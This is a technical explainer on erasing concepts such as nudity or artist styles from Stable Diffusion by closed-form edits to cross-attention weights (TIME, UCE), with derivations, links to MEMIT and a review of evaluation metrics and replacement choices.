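# Erasing concepts from image generators by closed-form edits to cross-attention, and why the edits miss reworded prompts

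## How a prompt steers the image, and where the edit is made

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Companies and research groups train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can reproduce things that their makers or other people don't want them to, such as nudity, the styles of living artists, copyrighted characters, and the faces of real people. Concept erasure means changing a model so that it stops producing one such thing and otherwise works as before. The fastest way to do this is a closed-form edit, which uses a formula to compute new values for a small part of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), with no further training. After an edit aimed at the word "nudity", the model handles that word much as it handles a harmless one. The edit is less effective against prompts that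 call for nudity in other words, because of how the model uses a prompt to produce a picture.

Most research on these edits uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, or the closely related 1.5. Both are old and small by 2026 standards, but *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026) still reports its nudity results on version 1.4. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, states that the training set contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms.

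### Why the weights and not a filter

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety filter, an image classifier that runs after generation and replaces any explicit picture with a black one. But anyone who has downloaded the code and the weights can switch it off. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried the public site lexica.art with examples they knew the filter would withhold, and the site generated the images, apparently without restriction. Blocking bad words in the prompt is no more reliable. The same researchers gathered 4,703 real prompts that tend to yield inappropriate pictures, and an automatic toxicity rating flagged only 1.5% of them.

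Developers can also clean the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on those 4,703 prompts. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and in 417 from version 2.0, roughly half as many. Some users thought the newer version's pictures were worse. Developers are unlikely to retrain a model each time an artist asks them to remove a style.

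Changing the weights of the finished model is appealing because it leaves no separate component to switch off, and the developer can publish the edited weights. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines how later fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they said that nobody could circumvent such an erasure, even with access to the weights. Editing the weights is still useful, since undoing the edit this way requires training a model rather than disabling a filter, but it falls well short of permanent removal.

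### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually, typically over about 50 steps. At each step, a neural network called the U-Net predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. These steps run on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach to save computation. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each location. A decoder turns the final grid back into pixels.

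The prompt comes in at every step. In fact the U-Net makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z, \varnothing)]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy image, $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $s$ is a number above 1 that sets how strictly the image follows the text. The empty prompt is an ordinary input to the model, so it is a natural neutral substitute for a word to be erased.

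### From words to keys and values

Before denoising begins, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then repeats the end marker until the sequence reaches a fixed length of 77 tokens. The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token, and a transformer network turns these vectors into 77 new ones, called embeddings.

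A word's embedding varies with the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEDiff* that each position in CLIP's text encoder draws only on the positions before it, so the vector for "dog" at the end of "a photo of a dog" differs from the one at the end of a longer description. Information also accumulates in later positions, including the padding after the prompt. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) masked embeddings and regenerated the picture to see which ones mattered. Masking any single embedding left the overall content intact, except for the start marker, which has no meaning of its own but is essential to the model. Masking the embeddings of the words changed the picture considerably, while masking an equal number of padding embeddings made almost no difference.

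The padding carries information about the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a single end-marker embedding was enough to produce a picture similar to the one from the full prompt. The most likely explanation is that several positions carry the gist of the prompt, so removing almost any one of them changes the picture little. An edit that neutralises the embedding of one word may therefore leave traces of that word's meaning in the positions after it.

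The embeddings enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Consider one such layer and one location in the image grid. From the image features at that location the layer computes a vector $q$, the query. From each embedding $c_i$ it computes two more vectors, a key and a value, by multiplying the embedding with two matrices that training has fixed:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

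These matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, are the key and value projections. The layer takes the dot product of the query with every key, which gives a score for each of the 77 positions. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the location is the average of the values under these weights:

$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

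$K$ and $V$ are the keys and values stacked in rows, and $m$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ only keeps the scores in a moderate range, and many papers omit it and write $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^\top)v$. If a prompt had two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the location would receive mostly the first token's value.

The keys determine where in the picture a token has influence, and the values determine what it contributes there. A token's attention weights across all locations form its attention map. The maps of different nouns stay fairly separate in a simple prompt, but Zhang and colleagues show that they overlap once a prompt describes several people and objects.

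### Where the edit goes

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, text affects the U-Net only through the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. If two embeddings, $c$ for "nudity" and $c^*$ for something harmless, had identical keys and values in every one of these layers, swapping one for the other would not change the U-Net's output. A closed-form edit is meant to achieve this by replacing $W_k$ and $W_v$ with matrices that map $c$ to the old keys and values of $c^*$, while changing the keys and values of other embeddings as little as possible.

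Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, were the first to edit these matrices by formula, with a method named TIME. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, developed it into UCE, the standard erasure method. The query changes with the picture and the denoising step, but $W_k$ and $W_v$ act only on the text, so a given prompt produces the same keys and values at every step and for every random seed. Editing the matrices therefore requires no images or simulated denoising, only the embeddings of some phrases. Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, finding the best new matrix is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and each layer can be solved separately. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value projections make up about 2.2% of the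 diffusion model's parameters. TIME edited all of them in around 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Gandikota and colleagues had already found a drawback of editing cross-attention in their 2023 erasure paper, which came before UCE. They compared how two similar pictures of a car were generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, which exchanges information between locations in the image, contributed whether or not the word was there. Editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ therefore changes what a given text can produce but not the U-Net's ability to draw the concept. The researchers recommended changing cross-attention to erase a named artist's style, and changing the other weights to erase nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt never mentions it. Closed-form erasure of nudity goes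 against that advice because it edits cross-attention. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) still faults UCE and similar methods for failing on concealed and adversarial prompts.

### Fine-tuning and intervention during generation

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention during generation. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same division.

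Fine-tuning changes the weights through many small steps of ordinary training. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and colleagues introduce Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which uses 1,000 such steps to train the U-Net to predict noise that points away from the concept when given the unwanted phrase. Fine-tuning can change any weight in the model, including those that act regardless of the text, but it takes far more computation per concept than a closed-form edit and can unintentionally damage other things the model can do.

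Intervening during generation leaves the model's weights unchanged. In Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, the U-Net makes a third noise prediction at every step, for a list of unwanted concepts, and the program steers the image away from those concepts. This needs no training, and the operator can adjust its strength. But as with a filter, a user who runs the model at home can leave this intervention out.

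### How researchers measure an erasure

An erasure can fail by letting the concept through or by spoiling other pictures, and researchers use different instruments for the two.

The usual source of prompts for the first is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 assembled by Schramowski and colleagues. They chose 26 keywords for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 matching pictures on Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion users' prompts. They matched the keyword to the picture rather than the wording, which helps explain why so few of the prompts contain offensive language. Two classifiers flagged 39% of the images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 as inappropriate overall, and 35% in the sexual category, though Schramowski and colleagues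 say one of the classifiers flags too many images.

The standard detector for nudity is NudeNet, which marks exposed body parts in an image and gives each detection a confidence score. The measured rate of nudity depends heavily on which detections researchers count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, while others count any exposed part on the detector's list. The confidence threshold matters as much, so a nudity rate means very little without it. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the share of images with a detection at four thresholds. For the same ESD model, the share falls from 5.32% at the most lenient threshold to 2.36% at 0.5 and 0.23% at the strictest.

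To measure damage to other pictures, researchers mostly use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They generate an image for each of many captions, often 30,000, and compute some of the following metrics.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP as having one encoder for images and one for text, trained to predict which images and texts belong together. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors the two encoders produce, and higher is better. Some papers multiply it by 100, but scores can differ between papers even after adjusting for this. An ESD model scores 0.260 in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* and between 30 and 31 in the UCE paper, so only comparisons within a paper are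 safe.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by the distance between their features in a trained vision network. Researchers use it to compare images generated from the same prompt and random seed before and after an edit. For content the edit should preserve, a low value is good because it means the edit hardly changed the picture.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. A vision network named Inception converts every image into a feature vector, and the FID is computed from the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set:

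$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike, so the score depends on the reference set. The unedited model's own images are a better reference than real photographs for judging what an edit has disturbed, because a comparison with photographs can miss a change that leaves the pictures equally realistic. In the UCE paper of Gandikota and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion has an FID of 14.49 against real COCO photographs, a UCE model with nudity erased has 14.84, and an ESD model with changes outside cross-attention has 14.16. By this measure, ESD seems to have improved the model slightly. Against the unedited model's own images, UCE has an FID of 1.82 and ESD 3.73, which shows that ESD changed the output more.

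## Computing the edit

In a given cross-attention layer, $W_{\text{old}}$ is either $W_k$ or $W_v$ before the edit, and $W$ is the same matrix after it. The embeddings $c$ and $c^*$ are columns of 768 numbers each in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edit should bring $Wc$ close to $W_{\text{old}}c^*$, the replacement's old output.

Infinitely many matrices do that, including some that would ruin the output for every other word, so $W$ must also stay close to $W_{\text{old}}$. These two requirements conflict, because any matrix that redirects $c$ must differ from $W_{\text{old}}$. The standard way to balance them is least squares, which picks the $W$ that minimizes the sum of the squared sizes of the errors.

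### TIME's formula

Orgad and colleagues built TIME to change what a model assumes, rather than to erase anything. In one of their examples the source phrase is "a pack of roses" and the destination phrase is "a pack of blue roses", and after the edit the model draws roses blue unless told otherwise. For erasure, the target phrase takes the place of the source and the replacement takes the place of the destination. Let $c_1,\dots,c_l$ be the embeddings of the source phrase's tokens, and let $c_i^*$ be the destination embedding matched with $c_i$. TIME minimises

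$$L(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2,\qquad v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_i^*$$

The first part is the squared error on the phrase. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries (written with the subscript $F$, for Frobenius), multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$ that sets how heavily changes are penalized. Statisticians call this penalty a ridge term. The full loss adds the same expression for the layer's other matrix, but the two expressions share no unknowns, so each matrix can be solved for separately.

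To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to every entry of $W$. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ multiplies the $b$-th number of $c_i$ and affects only the $a$-th number of the output. The derivative of $\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2$ with respect to that entry is therefore $2(Wc_i-v_i^*)_a(c_i)_b$. Arranged as a matrix, these derivatives are $2(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top$, a column times a row. The ridge term contributes $2\lambda(W-W_{\text{old}})$. At the minimum everything adds up to zero, and the factor 2 drops out:

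$$\sum_i (Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\lambda(W-W_{\text{old}})=0$$

Multiply out the brackets and collect the terms that contain $W$ on the left:

$$W\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)=\lambda W_{\text{old}}+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of the bracket gives TIME's solution:

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_{\text{old}}+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

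The loss is a sum of squares and has no maxima or saddle points, so this is its minimum.

The last step requires that the bracket has an inverse, and the ridge term is there partly to ensure it. A square matrix has an inverse when it sends no vector except zero to zero. Each product $c_ic_i^\top$ fails that test badly, since it responds only to the part of a vector that lies along $c_i$ and sends everything perpendicular to $c_i$ to zero. A short phrase supplies only a handful of these products, so their sum is blind to nearly all of the 768 dimensions. Put differently, the phrase contains no information about what $W$ should do in those directions. With $\lambda I$ added, any nonzero vector $x$ satisfies

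$$x^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)x=\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2+\sum_i(c_i\cdot x)^2\;\ge\;\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2>0$$

and the bracket cannot send $x$ to zero. The inverse exists, the solution is unique, and in the directions about which the phrase is silent the new matrix simply agrees with the old one.

Any positive $\lambda$ is enough in theory, but computers round numbers, and the inverse magnifies the rounding errors roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Orgad and colleagues found the formula numerically unstable below $\lambda=0.01$. Minimising the same loss by gradient descent would avoid the problem, but it would require choosing a learning rate and a number of steps, which a closed-form edit does not.

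### UCE's protected set

The ridge term resists change equally in all directions, whether or not real prompts depend on them. This weakness showed when Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once by adding all the phrases to the same two sums and raising $\lambda$ to 1,000. The edits had an 89% success rate on the edited prompts. But on neighbouring prompts that should have been unaffected, only 47% of images stayed the same, compared with 68% in their tests of single edits. Gandikota and colleagues describe the same kind of interference, in which an edit that makes doctors female may make teachers female too.

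Their remedy in UCE is to name the phrases that must not change. Let $E$ be the set of target embeddings and $P$ the protected set. The UCE objective is

$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The second sum has the same form as the first, with each protected phrase acting as its own replacement. The derivation above therefore carries over line by line and ends in

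$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

This formula no longer has a ridge term, so the second bracket may again not be invertible. Each phrase raises the bracket's rank by at most one, so with fewer than 768 phrases it has no inverse. In an appendix, Gandikota and colleagues handle this by adding 768 artificial members to the protected set, the coordinate directions $e_1,\dots,e_{768}$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.

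Those artificial members are the ridge term in another form. The column $We_j$ is just the $j$-th column of $W$. If every $e_j$ enters the protected set with weight $\lambda$, its members contribute

$$\lambda\sum_{j}\lVert We_j-W_{\text{old}}e_j\rVert^2=\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

to the objective, because adding up the squared changes column by column gives the squared change of the whole matrix. In the solution, the products $e_je_j^\top$ add up to the identity matrix, so the two brackets gain $\lambda W_{\text{old}}$ and $\lambda I$. If the protected set contains nothing else, the result is exactly TIME's formula. TIME is thus the special case of UCE that protects all directions a little and no phrase in particular.

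In practice people run UCE with both kinds of protection. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective with a separate weight for each, here $\mu$ for the protected phrases and $\lambda$ for the ridge:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\mu\sum_{P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2$$

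They set both weights to 0.1. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, with a weight of 1 on the protected phrases and a ridge weight of 0.5. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also includes the third term, both to help preservation and to guarantee that the matrix has an inverse. Other recent accounts of UCE print only the first two terms. That is enough to describe the idea, but a programmer who copied that formula and protected a few dozen phrases would get a matrix that has no inverse.

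Membership of the protected set is no guarantee. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, compare the edit to fitting a line through scattered points: the best line need not pass through any of them. For a single target $c$ they prove a lower bound on the damage. Let $N$ be the matrix that UCE inverts and $p$ a protected embedding. If

$$\langle N^{-1/2}c,\,N^{-1/2}p\rangle\;\ge\;r\,\langle N^{-1/2}c,\,N^{-1/2}c\rangle$$

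for some positive $r$, then the output for $p$ changes by at least $r$ times as much as the output for $c$. Multiplying by $N^{-1/2}$ rescales the space according to how the embeddings fill it, so the condition is about overlap between $p$ and $c$ after that rescaling.

The theorem is correct, but it does not establish when such overlap occurs. If the target and protected embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, some matrix satisfies all the requirements exactly. Overlap occurs when the list contains more vectors than there are dimensions, or when the ridge term conflicts with the requirements on the phrases. UCE nearly always needs the ridge term, so a protected phrase that resembles the target will usually shift somewhat, by an amount that depends on the weights.

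### The relation to MEMIT

UCE also generalises MEMIT, a method for changing facts in language models that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT can, for example, make a model complete a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "baseball". It edits matrices in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues treat such a matrix as an associative memory, in which an input vector (the key) encodes a subject and retrieves an output vector (the value) that encodes something about that subject. The terms are used differently in cross-attention, where the keys and values are both outputs and the text embedding is the input.

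Suppose that training left the matrix $W_0$ at the least-squares optimum for all the pairs it stores, with the inputs as the columns of $K_0$ and the outputs as the columns of $M_0$. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives $W_0K_0K_0^\top=M_0K_0^\top$. Now add new pairs $K_1$ and $M_1$. The best updated matrix $W_0+\Delta$ satisfies the same kind of equation for old and new pairs together:

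$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top)=M_0K_0^\top+M_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $M_0$, and what remains is the MEMIT update:

$$\Delta=(M_1-W_0K_1)K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad C_0=K_0K_0^\top$$

The first factor is the error that the old matrix makes on the new facts. The update depends on the old inputs only through $C_0$, which summarises how they are distributed, so it doesn't require a list of everything the language model memorised in training, which nobody has. Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a random sample of inputs and multiply it by a weight, typically 15,000.

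UCE takes the same form when one solves for the change in the matrix. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* states the UCE problem this way from the start. With the target embeddings as the columns of $C$ and their replacements as the columns of $C^*$,

$$\Delta=W_{\text{old}}(C^*-C)\,C^\top\,(CC^\top+H)^{-1}$$

where $H$ collects whatever holds the old behaviour in place. The three methods differ in their choice of $H$:

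| Method | Matrices it edits | $H$ | What $H$ stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | $W_k$ and $W_v$ in cross-attention | $\lambda I$ | all directions equally |
| UCE | $W_k$ and $W_v$ in cross-attention | $\mu\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I$ | chosen phrases, plus all directions |
| MEMIT | output matrices of feed-forward layers | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ | a random sample of ordinary inputs |

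In their derivation of this link, Gandikota and colleagues assume that the protected set covers most of what the diffusion model knows. The result holds without this assumption, because the desired outputs for protected phrases are defined as the old outputs, so $W_{\text{old}}$ fits them perfectly however few there are. MEMIT does need an assumption here, because the true stored outputs $M_0$ are unknown.

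UCE and MEMIT both fit the new associations only approximately. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, imposed the new fact as an exact constraint, and that relaxing this constraint to a least-squares term allowed MEMIT to insert a batch of facts in one update. UCE uses the same relaxation, so an erased phrase ends up near its replacement but seldom exactly on it.

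MEMIT is slower than its formula suggests. Gradient descent must first find the output vector that makes the model state the new fact. MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model) and recomputes the inputs after each edit, since changing one layer alters what later layers receive. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same recomputation. Cross-attention is simpler to edit. Every layer reads the embeddings directly from the text encoder, so editing one layer doesn't change the inputs to the other key and value projections. The desired outputs come from the model's own response to the replacement.

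MEMIT's success with rewording does not transfer easily to concept erasure. After Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the questions as originally worded and 89.7% of paraphrases. But MEMIT attaches each fact to the subject's name, and the paraphrases in their examples still contain that name. A generalised prompt for an erased concept leaves out the phrase to which the edit is attached.

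### The procedure

With the formula in hand, the edit takes five steps.

1. Run the text encoder on the target phrase, the replacement and every protected phrase. The edit does not change the encoder.
2. Decide which embedding of the target goes with which embedding of the replacement.
3. Build two matrices from the embeddings, $A=\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top+\mu\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I$ and $B=\sum_E c_ic_i^\top+\mu\sum_P c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I$.
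4. Invert $B$ and compute $T=AB^{-1}$.
5. In each cross-attention layer, replace $W_k$ with $W_kT$ and $W_v$ with $W_vT$.

The second step requires matching tokens, because a phrase has an embedding for each one. TIME pairs identical words. It pairs "roses" in "a pack of roses" with "roses" in "a pack of blue roses", and discards the embedding of "blue". The edit still captures the colour, because the text encoder has already added information about it to the embedding of "roses". To make the edit less dependent on one wording, Orgad and colleagues also add versions of both phrases that begin with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", and include all the matched pairs in the sums.

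This rule doesn't work for erasure, where the target and the replacement usually have no words in common. Gandikota and colleagues instead match the last token of the target with the last token of the replacement. They replace an artist with a general term such as "art", and "nudity" with the empty prompt, which has no words, so "nudity" has to be matched with one of the markers that the tokenizer adds. Last-token matching works well when the final position summarizes the phrase. It is riskier with a phrase such as "golf ball", because the edit changes the output for "ball" in that context, but the sums never include the embedding of "golf" as a target.

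The fourth and fifth steps use the fact that $W_{\text{old}}$ factors out of the solution. Each desired output is a product with the old matrix, $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_i^*$, so the solution has the form $W=W_{\text{old}}T$. The matrix $T$ depends only on embeddings and weights, so it is the same for the keys and values in all 16 layers, and one inversion is enough for all 32 matrices. The size of $B$ does not depend on the number of phrases, so erasing a hundred phrases takes little more computation than erasing one.

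The edited model therefore processes an embedding $x$ as the original model would have processed $Tx$. The edit amounts to placing one linear map, $T$, between the text encoder and the U-Net, which the developer then multiplies into the weights.

For comparison, Orgad and colleagues instead retrained the text encoder for 4,000 steps so that its embeddings would produce the same keys and values. Training took ten minutes, and the resulting pictures were often incoherent. Each method's score was the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for how far its edits carried over to related prompts and one for how well it left other prompts alone. TIME scored 66.6%, and the best of seven retraining settings scored 52.1%. The gap is large, though it comes from only eight edits.

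Results on the same small set of edits support changing keys and values together. Editing only the values produced the change in 59.8% of images for related prompts, and editing both produced it in 67.8%. Editing both also caused a few more unwanted changes, as the share of unrelated images that stayed the same fell from 69.4% to 65.4%.

UCE is nearly as fast as TIME, which took 0.4 seconds on an RTX 3080 graphics card. Gong and colleagues timed UCE at 1.2 seconds on the similar RTX 3090. On the same card, fine-tuning took 3,720 seconds (just over an hour) with ESD and 1,400 seconds with Concept Ablation. Gong and colleagues' own method, which repeats the closed-form edit several times, took 3.4 seconds.

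### One target and one replacement

The general formula hides how simple the edit is. Its character becomes clear with one target embedding $c$, one replacement embedding $c^*$, no protected phrases and a ridge weight $\lambda$. The change in the matrix is then

$$\Delta=W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,c^\top(\lambda I+cc^\top)^{-1}$$

There is no need to work out the inverse in full. Multiplying the row $c^\top$ by the bracket gives

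$$c^\top(\lambda I+cc^\top)=\lambda c^\top+(c^\top c)\,c^\top=(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)\,c^\top$$

so the bracket only rescales $c^\top$, and its inverse undoes the rescaling:

$$c^\top(\lambda I+cc^\top)^{-1}=\frac{c^\top}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

Put this into $\Delta$ and apply the new matrix $W=W_{\text{old}}+\Delta$ to any embedding $x$:

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}x+\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$$

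The edit adds a vector to the old output of every embedding $x$. This vector always points from the target's old output towards the replacement's, and its size depends on the dot product $c\cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ extends in the direction of $c$. If $x$ is perpendicular to $c$, its output doesn't change. How the edit affects any other prompt therefore depends on the dot products between that prompt's embeddings and $c$.

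For the target itself, $x=c$ and the fraction becomes $\lVert c\rVert^2/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$. If $\beta$ denotes this number, which lies between 0 and 1,

$$Wc=(1-\beta)\,W_{\text{old}}c+\beta\,W_{\text{old}}c^*$$

The target's new output is a mixture of its old output and the replacement's output, and $\beta$ is the replacement's share. When $\lambda$ is positive, $\beta$ stays below 100%.

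A small case makes the arithmetic visible. This is an illustration with invented numbers in three dimensions, not data from a model. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every vector is its own output. Let the target be $c=(1,0,0)$, the replacement $c^*=(0,1,0)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The two brackets in TIME's formula are

$$\lambda W_{\text{old}}+c^*c^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0\\1&0.1&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda I+cc^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0&0\\0&0.1&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

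Without the ridge, the second matrix would have zeros in the last two places on its diagonal and could have no inverse. With the ridge, inverting it means inverting the three diagonal numbers, and the product is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0&0\\0.91&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the new output for the target, $Wc=(0.09,\,0.91,\,0)$. The short formula gives the same answer, since $\beta=1/(1+0.1)\approx0.91$. The new output is 91% the replacement's output and 9% the target's old output. Stable Diffusion's embeddings have much larger norms than the one in this example, so the same $\lambda$ leaves far less of the old output.

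## Choosing the target phrase, the replacement and what to protect

The formula leaves several decisions to the person who runs it: which phrase to target, what to put in its place, how large to make $\lambda$, and which phrases to protect. The shift that a one-target edit adds to the output of an embedding $x$ separates the effects of most of these decisions:

$$\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$$

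The target phrase determines which prompts change, through the dot product $c\cdot x$. The replacement appears only in the second factor, so it sets the direction and length of the shift. The ridge weight $\lambda$ shrinks the shift by the same factor for every $x$.

### The target phrase

An artist's name is a convenient target because most prompts that ask for the style contain it, whereas prompts for nudity share no such label. Gandikota and colleagues erased the single word "nudity" in one experiment and, in another, a list of 20 sensitive terms including "violence", "weapons" and "theft". A longer list takes almost no extra computation, but each phrase adds its own shift, which causes more side effects on neighbouring prompts.

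The words around a name matter too, because a token's embedding depends on the tokens before it. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which presents a training-free method for a newer type of image generator, pairs "a painting by [artist]" with "a painting", so that the two prompts differ only in the artist.

### The replacement

Later work suggests that UCE's replacements, "art" for an artist and the empty prompt for nudity, damage the rest of the model more than some alternatives would.

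*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares seven replacements for the same target: a synonym, two related concepts, a general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The tests covered 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles. For each kind, the researchers generated 500 images and used a classifier to check whether the object appeared. A synonym did the least damage to other objects but also erased the target least. The empty prompt did about as much damage as an unrelated concept. Among the replacements that were not synonyms, a closely related concept did the least damage in all five groups, for example "Clumber spaniel" as the replacement for "English springer".

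Whatever the replacement, erasing a concept mainly damaged concepts close to it. Erasing one dog breed harmed other breeds but left most vehicles unaffected. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse whatever the researchers erased.

These experiments used fine-tuning, but the formula for a closed-form edit predicts much the same pattern. The replacement $c^*$ does not appear in $c\cdot x$, so it cannot change which embeddings the edit reaches. It does change how far they move, because a nearby $c^*$ makes $W_{\text{old}}(c^*-c)$ short. *SELECT* (2025) describes concept erasure in general as redirecting a target towards a replacement while holding other behaviour fixed, which also suggests that the pattern carries over to closed-form edits. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that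 a distant replacement requires large weight changes, which harm other concepts, but that a replacement too close to the target leaves the target in place.

The replacement that best spares other concepts may be unacceptable for other reasons. Someone who removes a living artist's style at the artist's request would not want the prompt to produce another living artist's style instead, and the same goes for the faces of real people. For objects, *Differential Vector Erasure* uses a more cautious rule, replacing the target with its parent category if there is a clear one and otherwise with a clearly different member of the same category. It also uses a language model to choose replacements by this rule, with the added condition that the replacement must not imply the target.

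Other methods search for the replacement numerically. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduces Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches during training for a mixture of concepts that maximises two errors. The first is the gap between the target's output and the replacement's, which rules out synonyms. The second is the damage that training has done to the replacement itself, which favours concepts close to the target because training damages them most. For "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

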